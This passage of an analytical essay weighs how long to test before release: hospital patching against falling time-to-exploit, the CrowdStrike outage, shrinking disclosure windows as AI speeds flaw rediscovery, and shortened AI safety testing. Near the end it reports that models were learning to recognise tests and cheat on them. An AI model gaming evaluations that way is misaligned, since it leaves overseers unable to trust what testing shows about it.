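d* = ln(mB/W) / m

As before, B is the expected loss with no testing and m is the rate at which testing removes danger (0.693 when the danger halves daily).

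| Daily chance of a successful attack | Expected loss per day of waiting | Best length of test | Danger of a crash remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | 6.1 days | 1% |
| 0.05% | $5,000 | 3.8 days | 7% |
| 0.2% | $20,000 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| 0.5% | $50,000 | 11 hours | 72% |
| 1% | $100,000 | None | 100% |

If the hospital acts before the attackers, it avoids a $10 million loss. This prize is fixed, since a breach costs the same whether the attackers would have come within a week or a year. The best test is therefore always shorter when attackers are faster.

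The best test length depends only on the ratio between the two losses. If the hospital bears a tenth of the harm from either a crash or a breach, it chooses the same length as someone who counts all the harm. If the shares differ, it chooses the wrong length. Suppose it bears half the harm from a crash, through cancelled operations, but only a tenth of the harm from a breach, because patients bear the rest. It would then test for 2.3 days too long. A manager who expects blame for crashes but not for breaches would also test for too long.

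A steady daily chance of attack is a simplification, because attackers usually need time to turn a patch into a working attack. If they always needed four days, the hospital could test for three at no extra risk. But if they were already using the flaw before the patch came out, testing would add risk from the first day.

### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures attackers' speed by time-to-exploit, the average number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack using the flaw. A negative value means that, on average, the attacks came before the patch. The latest figure, for 2025, is an estimated −7 days (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The earlier figures come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's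 Mandiant* and prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*.

| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimated) |

This average combines two kinds of flaw. Attackers exploit zero-days before a patch exists and n-days only afterwards. Zero-days made up 62 percent of the exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2021–22 data and 70 percent in 2023. If attacks on zero-days always began 30 days before the patch and attacks on n-days 60 days after it, this shift alone would move the average from 4 days to −3, without attackers getting faster at exploiting either kind. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that n-day attacks have also been arriving sooner after disclosure, so the mix explains only part of the fall.

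Some of the fall may come from better detection of zero-day attacks. The 2023 average also leaves out 15 of the 138 flaws because their delays were unusually long. Two of those delays exceeded six months, and adding back only those two would raise the average from 5 days to about 8. But CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* explains that the true times may be shorter than the published ones, because victims often don't disclose when an attack first occurred, or give only the month or quarter.

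The main problem for a hospital deciding how long to test an update is that time-to-exploit measures the first known attack anywhere, not the hospital's own chance of being attacked. Attackers may use a zero-day against a few chosen targets at first and more widely later. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch in July 2025, and three more did so after it. Prompt patching can therefore still be worthwhile when the average time-to-exploit is negative.

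The average also covers only exploited flaws, which are rare. Google counted 141 exploited flaws among those disclosed from January to August 2026, while more than 67,000 new flaws entered the public catalogue by late September, a ratio of roughly two in a thousand. Most patches can wait for a full test, provided the organisation can identify the urgent ones.

Many organisations take far longer to fix flaws than any sensible test would require. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) compares Mandiant's series with figures from the security company Edgescan, according to which serious flaws in web applications take roughly 48 to 76 days to fix, with little improvement over the years. Much of that time probably goes on waiting for staff, approval or a convenient moment to restart a system. Cutting those waits would reduce exposure without shortening the test.

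### Attackers with AI

AI had not yet contributed much when the series fell to −7 days. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and it attributed most successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures.

The evidence from 2026 is stronger. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, about two thirds more per month. Its researchers attribute the increase to faster attacks on high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days (Greig 2026, *Google*). They think attackers may be using language models to compare software versions and read disclosure notices. After a flaw in BeyondTrust's software was disclosed in February, one group exploited it within four days and five more did so within seven. An AI agent had found the flaw, but Google did not show that AI wrote the attacks.

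Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that by November, Google and Mandiant had found one AI framework that exploited patched flaws with no human input. This shortens the time defenders have to test an update safely.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It named Artex as the most prominent of several frameworks that attackers had taken over from security testers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that Artex was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. The NCSC says these tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

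However, the NCSC found that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Some of its examples, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs, do not need a patch, so shortening tests would not help with them.

The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily for now. A hospital that can stop an attack in progress has a smaller expected loss from each day without a patch, so it can test for longer. But defenders now have less time to catch an intrusion. In intrusions where one group breaks in and passes its access to another, the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

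AI is also increasing the number of patches defenders have to test. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that large vendors now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. If attackers target two in a thousand flaws, an update that fixes 200 has about a one in three chance of including at least one they target. Delaying such an update is riskier than delaying a single fix, but the update is probably also more likely to break something because it makes so many changes.

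On 1 December the NCSC called for a response to what it described as a step change in AI's hacking ability. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as reducing what is reachable from the internet and patching within hours. In the hospital example, the best test length falls from nearly four days to about 11 hours when the daily chance of a successful attack rises tenfold to 0.5 percent.

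### Three days for the most dangerous flaws

In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) changed the deadlines for federal civilian agencies. Its notice of the new directive, CISA (2026), warns that AI may further narrow the time between a patch and the first attacks. Agencies must now sort flaws by four criteria:

- whether the affected system is reachable from the internet
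- whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw
- whether they can automate the attack
- how much control a successful attack would give them.

The most dangerous combinations have a deadline of three days, including weekends. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), an article from Taiwan's iThome, reports that CISA had mostly allowed 14 to 21 days for flaws under attack. Other flaws now have 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade. The directive therefore gives agencies the least time where delay is most dangerous.

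For the hospital in the example, three full days of testing would be the best choice if the daily chance of attack were about 0.09 percent. A system open to the internet, with a flaw that attackers are already exploiting automatically, could easily face a higher chance. On those invented costs, the three-day deadline doesn't force agencies to test too little. An agency that needs more time can also switch the system off or disconnect it from the internet, which stops the attackers without relying on an untested patch.

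CISA has already set such short deadlines. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 27 October 2026) reported an order that left agencies two days to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The extent of successful attacks was still unclear, so CISA acted before it knew how much harm waiting would do.

### The CrowdStrike outage

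A hospital that tests its own updates can at least decide for itself when one is safe to install, even if it decides wrongly. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike put new versions of the software through functional, endurance, stress and performance tests, and then through Microsoft's certification programme. It released Rapid Response Content, the patterns that tell the sensor which behaviour to look for, separately and without a new certification. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes this content as configuration data that lets the sensor respond to new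 threats "at operational speed".

The fault began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The template defined 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The tests missed the mismatch because the patterns in all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never needed to read the missing value. The first several sets of patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there, so they worked normally.

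On 19 July the company released two more sets, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked both on the basis that the sensor would supply 21 values, as the definition specified, and passed them. When the sensors next received a relevant event from Windows, they tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. They had no safeguard against reading past the end of the list, so Windows crashed. The sensor loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

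Two further checks could have limited the damage. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the template with one set of patterns, but it did not run each later set through a working sensor before release. It also did not send the new content to a small group of computers first, a practice it adopted after the outage. Customers had little control over when the content arrived, so even a careful hospital could not have tested it beforehand.

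CrowdStrike corrected the file the same day. Its *Technical Details on Today's Outage* explains that computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they don't use the file. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the Windows sensors were online again.

### Why the faster path had fewer tests

The need to respond quickly to attackers is a good reason to release detection updates through a separate path. If every new detection pattern had to go through full certification, attackers could use a new technique freely in the meantime. But the need for speed is a much weaker reason to skip a short test on a real sensor. Windows programs use named pipes constantly, so a test computer would probably have crashed within minutes.

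Suppose one update in 10,000 would crash 8.5 million computers, costing customers $500 for each, or $4.25 billion in all. An hour's test that catches such faults then saves $425,000 per update on average. If a successful attack costs $10 million, skipping the test is worthwhile only for an update that would prevent about one attack a day across all customers. Routine updates probably wouldn't prevent that many, but a few updates might, for instance while an attack is spreading quickly.

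Commercial rivalry could make a security company release updates sooner than its customers would want. If it misses an attack that a competitor detects, it may lose customers, who can compare detection speeds more easily than they can judge how well an update was tested. When a faulty update crashes its customers' computers, the company bears only part of the cost. If the company's loss is a larger fraction of its customers' losses after a missed attack than after a crash, it will test too little, which is the reverse of the hospital's mistake.

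There is no direct evidence that rivalry shaped the lighter path. CrowdStrike's analysis does not discuss competitors, though a company explaining an outage to its customers would have little reason to blame its own commercial haste. A monopoly would also have needed a fast way to respond to attackers, so the path's existence isn't evidence of rivalry either.

Neither kind of pressure on 19 July explains why engineers missed the mismatch in February. As at Knight Capital, an old fault remained hidden until a routine change triggered it. CrowdStrike most likely tested the content so little because the company thought of it as data rather than software, trusted the validator, and had seen earlier releases succeed. The need for speed may have made that confidence easier to accept, but even a company in a hurry could have spared a few minutes to run the file on one computer.

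## Vulnerability disclosure: how long a flaw stays secret

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells the vendor privately and withholds the details while the vendor prepares a fix. The vendor has to finish its checks within this disclosure window. Until the vendor has written a patch, a hospital that uses the software has nothing to test, and its records are safe mainly because few people know about the flaw. That protection weakens as more people search the software for flaws.

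### From report to publication

The free software curl, which transfers data over the internet, has billions of installations. Its founder describes how the project handles a suspected flaw in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Only the finder and a team of seven maintainers can see a new report, and someone usually replies within an hour. The team then spends a few hours to several days questioning the finder and trying to reproduce the problem. It rejects most reports. If the flaw is real, the team and the finder work out what triggers it and how severe it is. They also write a first patch, partly to make sure they have understood the flaw.

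The curl project normally publishes a flaw's details with its next release, but a serious flaw can change the schedule. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced that the team had brought its October release forward by a few weeks because of one report. That release also fixed 21 less serious flaws.

This process contains three checks. The maintainers confirm that the flaw exists, test that the patch removes it without breaking anything else, and look for variants, which are similar flaws elsewhere in the code. Finders compete for credit and money, which can shorten the first check before they send a report. The vendor is racing anyone who might find the same flaw and use it in an attack, which puts pressure on patch testing and the search for variants.

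### The half-life of a secret

A secret flaw is useful to a vendor, which can fix it before anyone attacks, and to a spy agency, which can use it to break into computers. Both lose some of that advantage when somebody else finds the flaw, an event known as rediscovery. If other people find a share p of secret flaws within a time t, and they do so at a steady rate, the half-life of the secret is

h = t × ln 2 / −ln(1 − p)

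At a rediscovery rate of 10 percent a year, for example, the half-life is about 6.6 years.

Two studies from 2017 reached different estimates of how often separate parties find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart's RAND Corporation report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined 207 zero-days that a private research group had gathered over 14 years. According to CyberScoop, it estimated that outsiders discover 5.7 percent of such a collection within a year and 40 percent within 14 years. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined 2,679 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that two parties had independently reported the same flaw in 12.7 percent of cases.

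| Flaws | Share that others found | Period | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private collection | 5.7% | 1 year | 12 years |
| RAND's private collection | 0.87% | 90 days | 20 years |
| All four programs | 12.7% | 1 year | 5 years |
| Chrome | 10.8% | 1 year | 6 years |
| Chrome | 9.5% | 3 months | 21 months |
| Android | 21.9% | 1 year | 2.8 years |
| Android | 20.2% | 3 months | 9 months |

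Much of the gap probably exists because the studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND's collection was meant to resemble an intelligence agency's, and an agency has good reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues studied serious flaws in popular open-source software, which many people search, often for money. Rediscovery also varies with severity. The bounty company Bugcrowd told them that its users rediscovered 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws but 28.1 percent of those one level down.

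The two teams also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as rediscovered when it became public, so they missed anyone else who found it and kept quiet. The journalist Hanno Böck objects that nobody can know the true rate from one collection without seeing what every other group has found. Herr and colleagues counted repeat reports of a flaw, so they also missed people who kept quiet. They could count reports only until a patch came out, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that.

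That cutoff helps explain why more than 60 percent of the repeats for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first report. It also means the one-year half-lives in the table are probably too long. For a vendor with 90 days to fix a flaw, the three-month figures are a better guide. Herr and colleagues first published higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, but for the final version they removed repeats that came from the same person or from Google's own automated testing.

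### AI tools that find the same flaws

By 2026, maintainers were describing much faster rediscovery. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), Linux kernel developer Willy Tarreau wrote that reports to the kernel's security list had grown from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. He said the list also now received duplicate reports every day from different people who had found the same flaw, often with similar tools, and that this had never happened before.

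Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, also reported that independent groups using AI were finding the same flaws during the embargo, the period when everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that the file-sharing software project Samba had received more than one report of "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws. The invalid reports were each wrong in a different way, so a duplicate report is some evidence that a flaw is real.

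If all of Samba's repeat reports arrived within 90 days, a secret flaw there has a half-life of about five months, compared with nine months for Android and 21 for Chrome in the 2017 data. But Bagnall gave no period for the repeats, and Bagnall's figure of a third is an impression rather than a count.

For some flaws, the half-life of secrecy may be a few days. New Linux documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, says that several researchers using AI find the same flaws at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, considers such flaws "pretty much by definition not secret". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* reports that the project now tells finders to treat these flaws as public and send them directly to the relevant maintainers.

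Some AI searches overlap less. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had 45 AI agents look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents that could coordinate and choose where to look found many flaws that independently assigned agents missed, and the two sets of results overlapped surprisingly little. A flaw that a popular tool finds with an obvious request may therefore stay secret for only days, while one that takes an unusual search to find could stay secret much longer.

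Duplicate reports also come only from people who chose to report, and attackers can use the same tools without telling anyone. So far, though, there is little sign that attackers concentrate on the same flaws. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports that the security company VulnCheck found attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws discovered with AI than other flaws in the first half of 2026, and did not exploit them any faster. One reason may be that many of these flaws are too minor to be worth attacking.

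### Bounties and unverified reports

A bug bounty usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, so a finder who spends a day confirming it might lose the money to someone else. On a $1,000 bounty, that day costs the finder an average of about $5 if the flaw's secrecy has a half-life of five months, and $500 if the half-life is one day.

The curl project's bug bounty attracted many false reports written with AI. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one about a function that did not exist, with made-up evidence of a crash. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. It blamed the bounty for creating "too strong incentives" to invent flaws (quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*).

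The false reports came before daily duplicates became common, so fast rediscovery was probably not their main cause. A simpler explanation is that senders did almost none of the work their reports created. If a report takes five minutes to generate and has a 1 percent chance of earning $1,000, it is worth $10 on average to the sender, even if the maintainers spend hours disproving it. With that incentive, people would send unchecked reports even if they had no rivals.

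By April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, but they were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the share of reports that were confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15 to 16 percent, at least as high as before AI-written reports became common. Ending the bounty may have discouraged people from inventing flaws. But reports to the Linux kernel list also went from mostly false to mostly correct around the same time, so better AI models probably explain much of the improvement.

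Accurate reports still need checking, and each one takes curl's maintainers hours to days. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Daniel's week* that about ten a day were arriving in late October. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that ignoring anything produced with AI, as some people urge the project to do, would leave users exposed to real flaws.

On 5 November an Anthropic scanning service, which curl had asked to join, reported 45 vulnerabilities in a single e-mail. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described, so a team that applied the patch without confirming the report to save time would have made curl less safe.

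### Incomplete fixes

A correct report can still lead to a bad patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has several times seen a vendor's first patch be incomplete or accidentally introduce another vulnerability (Google Project Zero, 2019). Haste is one possible reason, but engineers can also misunderstand a flaw when they have plenty of time.

Looking for variants is the easiest of the three checks to postpone, because the vendor can release a patch for the reported flaw without it. But the patch shows attackers what kind of mistake to look for. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who, whenever curl publishes a new set of fixes, search for gaps in them and for similar mistakes. Anything the vendor missed may now be found within days, when it might once have gone unnoticed for months.

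Suppose a patch is ready, but searching for variants would take another week. With a half-life of five months, waiting adds a 3 percent chance that someone else finds the original flaw. If releasing the patch without the search has a 20 percent chance of exposing a variant, and either discovery would do the same harm, the vendor should wait. If the half-life is below about 22 days, the vendor should release the patch first and finish the search afterwards. Fast rediscovery can therefore justify a shorter check before release, even for a vendor that counts all the harm to its users.

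To get more checking done before each release, the curl project has asked people since 26 October 2026 to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. These make up more than 90 percent of submissions. Anyone can now help assess a report or find gaps in a proposed fix. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws, which is why more serious ones remain private. The project also made the change because its maintainers were exhausted and could no longer keep up.

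### How a fixed window works

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to disclose flaws. Google Project Zero recalls that many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. A vendor bears only part of the harm when attackers exploit its software, so it may prefer to assign its engineers to other work. A deadline gives it a stronger reason to act, because if it misses the date, customers will read about a flaw it has not fixed.

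The deadline can also protect testing. If the finder has promised to wait 90 days and the vendor has a patch by day 50, the vendor can test it for another 40 days without the finder publishing first. But attackers and other researchers haven't made that promise and can act at any time, so it protects testing less than a rule that makes every competitor wait.

A long window is therefore safe only if rediscovery is slow. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the researcher Himanshu Anand thinks the 90-day window rests on four assumptions: the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw, any other finders will take a while, the vendor has a comfortable head start, and attackers need days or weeks to exploit a new patch. He argues that none of these still holds.

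Organisations have chosen quite different windows, and Project Zero has changed its own several times.

| Policy | When the finder publishes |
|---|---|
| Yahoo, as of 2015 | After 90 days |
| Zero Day Initiative, a programme that collects flaws from researchers, as of 2015 | After 120 days |
| Project Zero, from February 2015 | After 90 days, or up to 14 days later if the vendor has scheduled a patch |
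| Project Zero, from 2020 | After 90 days, even if the vendor finishes early |
| Project Zero, from 2021 | 30 days after a patch released within the 90 days |
| Project Zero, from November 2026 | After 90 days, with no extra time |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | After 60 days |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | After 30 days |

The figures for Yahoo and the Zero Day Initiative come from Google (2015). Flaws already under attack have had a much shorter deadline of seven days, with up to three days' grace, according to Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

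Two of the changes gave users more time to install patches. In 2020 Project Zero began waiting the full 90 days before publishing, even when a vendor fixed the flaw sooner. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* adds that the team would add an incomplete fix to the original report instead of opening a new one, so a vendor presumably could not gain another 90 days by fixing a flaw badly. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* explains that the 30 days added in 2021 let organisations install a patch before the technical details came out.

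In 2025 the team began announcing each report within about a week. The announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that a fix often has to pass through several companies. For example, a chipmaker may repair its driver long before a phone manufacturer includes the repair in an update. An early announcement lets the manufacturer know that a fix should be coming.

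Willis argued that this would not help attackers, since everyone already knows that complex software has flaws. That was probably true when finding a flaw took an expert weeks. But attackers can use an AI tool to search a named product with little effort, so even a hint about where to look may now help them.

### How often vendors meet the deadline

Vendors usually fix flaws before the deadline. By late July 2025, Project Zero had set 90-day deadlines for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch. Since 2015, when the 14-day grace period began, vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days, or about 85 percent. They fixed another 238 during the grace period and missed both deadlines for the other 60.

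Four fifths of the fixes that missed day 90 arrived within the next two weeks. Vendors seem to plan around whichever deadline applies to them, much as drug reviewers' decisions cluster near their target dates. So a shorter window would probably speed up many fixes, but this pattern doesn't show whether those fixes would be as good.

Google Project Zero also reports that one vendor responded 40 percent faster over seven years, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own examples, without a comparison group, and vendors may have had other reasons to improve. Still, many earlier fixes took more than six months, so the deadline probably had some effect.

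Vendors have objected to Project Zero's 90-day deadline since the beginning. *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (MacRumors, 2015) reports that Project Zero added the 14-day grace period after a dispute in which it published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed within 90 days. Some vendors' monthly updates fell just after the deadline, so without a short extension Project Zero would have published flaws days before their patches. It has allowed longer extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws.

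Another problem is that some vendors fix the flaws Project Zero reports before flaws that have no deadline, which is harmful if the other flaws are more dangerous. Project Zero recommends that more researchers set deadlines, so that vendors have to rank flaws by their likely impact. But a small open-source project that gets ten new reports a day might not be able to meet a deadline for each.

The most serious objection is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Google Project Zero replies that its reports usually reveal only one of the several flaws an attacker needs, and that turning a report into a working attack takes skill and time. It adds that attackers who can do that could generally find another way in. This defence is weaker now that AI can do more of the work for less skilled attackers.

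### From 90 days to 30

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero announced that it would cut its disclosure window to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives two main reasons: AI has made attackers more likely to find a flaw during the embargo, and it lets them use a patch to work out how to exploit the flaw almost immediately.

The value of a shorter window depends on the half-life. If people find flaws at a steady rate, the chance that somebody else finds a secret flaw before publication is:

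| Half-life of the secret | 90-day window | 60-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 years | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 months | 34% | 24% | 13% |
| 1 month | 88% | 75% | 50% |

At the half-lives researchers estimated in 2017 from annual rates, cutting the disclosure window to 30 days would have barely reduced the risk that someone else finds the flaw before the window ends. At a half-life of five months, the same cut lowers that risk by 21 percentage points. At a half-life of one month, there is still an even chance that someone else finds the flaw within 30 days, so the Linux project's decision to handle such flaws in public is reasonable.

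Vendors warned Silvanovich's team that cutting the disclosure window immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws while companies were still improving their processes. They also thought some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. The team therefore chose to shorten the window in stages, though it expects the benefits of secrecy to keep falling.

The team has also dropped the extra 30 days for installing patches. If a vendor fixed a flaw on day 80, users used to have until day 110 before the details came out, but now they have only until day 90. Silvanovich argues that the old period created a false sense of secrecy, because attackers could already learn the details from the patch. Bagnall points out that attackers' ability to do this makes it more important for everyone to patch at the same time. Both can be right, since hiding details after a patch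 may be pointless even though an embargo beforehand helps software distributors prepare their updates together.

Project Zero will start setting publication dates without first deciding whether a flaw is fixed, though it will still tell vendors when a fix fails. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and negotiating with vendors over each fix takes too long. The change removes one reason to rush a patch, since a vendor can no longer gain 30 days of secrecy by releasing one on day 89. But from 2028, a vendor that wants to give its users two weeks to install a patch will have only 16 days to confirm the report, write the fix, test it and look for variants.

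## AI laboratories: how long a lead lasts and how long testing gets

An AI company testing a new model can only guess when a rival will release a better one, whereas a software vendor with a disclosure deadline knows when its secrecy will end. The AI company also mostly decides for itself how long to test.

### How far apart the laboratories are

Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are only a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the whole passage. Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay is a large sacrifice, so he had a reason to describe the gaps as short. But his figures fit the median gaps of 2.6 to 4.8 months between leading labs' advances on benchmarks, and the roughly eight months that GLM-5.3 took to come close to Mythos at exploiting software flaws.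 The best open models are Chinese, so the gap between US and Chinese models is also roughly how long the public waits for an open model as good as the leaders'.

If leads end unpredictably, their half-life is the median gap. A 30-day test then uses up 13 to 23 percent of a fixed prize when the rival is another leading lab, and a six-month test uses up 57 to 79 percent. When the rival is a Chinese developer 6 to 12 months behind, the 30-day test uses up only 5.5 to 11 percent.

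These gaps are mostly between released models, so two companies that appear level may be months apart in what they have internally. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Mythos while the company held it back from general release.

### Why a lead can pay after rivals catch up

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper training helps both followers and leaders. More companies can afford to build a model of a given quality, but every company can also build a better model for the same money. The company with the largest budget therefore tends to move ahead again while others reach its old position.

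Pilz and colleagues add that some abilities appear suddenly once a model is good enough, and the leader can then sell them with little competition until others catch up. In fields such as trading and litigation, where customers mainly want to beat an opponent, even a slightly better model may win most of the business. If further improvements stop mattering to customers, the leader's advantage shrinks, though the leader may keep its customers by building the model into software they already use.

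How much a company loses by delaying a release for safety testing depends partly on why its lead continues to benefit it. If customers choose a supplier during the lead and then stay, the total gain is nearly fixed, so each day of testing gives up a larger share of it when the lead is shorter. Delay matters less when the advantage comes from a larger budget, because a company that releases one model a month late still has the computers to build the next one.

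Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that each company's spending stays constant and that all companies benefit equally from better methods. In practice, the largest companies have kept raising their spending and keep some of their methods secret, both of which help the leader stay ahead.

### What a month of testing costs now

The best evidence that AI research has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its staff spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

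The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. On an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

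Suppose a lead used to have a half-life of 120 days, and all the leading companies have sped up equally. Rivals then close the same capability gap in proportionally less time.

| Speed of progress | Half-life | Cost of a 30-day test with a fixed prize of $100 million | Cost with a fixed flow of $1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old speed | 120 days | $16 million | $28 million |
| 1.3 times | 92 days | $20 million | $27 million |
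| 2 times | 60 days | $29 million | $25 million |
| 3 times | 40 days | $41 million | $23 million |

Doubling the speed nearly doubles the cost of the test if the prize is fixed, but slightly lowers it if the flow is fixed. The calculation also assumes that rivals keep up. If only Anthropic had sped up, its lead would grow and testing would cost it less. When METR included all developers' models in the analysis, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others, so the gap between the two estimates does not show how much rivals have sped up.

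The half-life of a lead may keep shrinking. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

Faster progress also makes evaluations outdated sooner. During METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company made about as much progress as it used to make in five months. If a company keeps its test at 30 days as progress speeds up, its private models will be further ahead of the tested model when the test ends.

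### Reports of shorter tests

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* repeats these findings and quotes a current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

OpenAI replied that it still made safety a priority, using automated tools and tests of nearly final models. Automation could explain much of the fall in testing time without any loss of rigor, since a program can finish in hours what takes a person weeks. But some OpenAI researchers claimed that the company had stopped testing rigorously for risks such as help with making biological weapons, and automation doesn't rebut that claim. Testing a nearly final model can also miss faults that appear in the last stage of training.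 The newspaper's report is good evidence that testers had less time, but weaker evidence of how many more faults they missed.

Outside evaluators gave a similar account in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026. Some described getting "just days instead of weeks" to test a model before its release. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Testing had also become harder because models were learning to recognise tests and cheat on them. Good tests had become expensive too. One company that wanted to test whether models could exploit unpublished flaws would have had to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for each flaw.

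Evaluators have an interest in asking for more time, but they risk losing access if they complain, because companies let them in voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side" and blamed the short testing periods and limited access on this dependence.

| Model | Time before release | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Six months for testers | *Financial Times* report |
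| OpenAI's models, early 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | *Financial Times* report |
| Several companies' models, mid-2026 | Days instead of weeks for some outside testers | Evaluators who spoke to Axios |
| Anthropic's Mythos class, 2026 | About four months from internal use to general release | Dates of use and release |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Not released after it did badly in internal tests | OpenAI |

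These figures don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic's four months include time spent building safeguards, and a company can hold a model for months while giving outside testers only the last few days. The table therefore doesn't show that every kind of testing has shortened.

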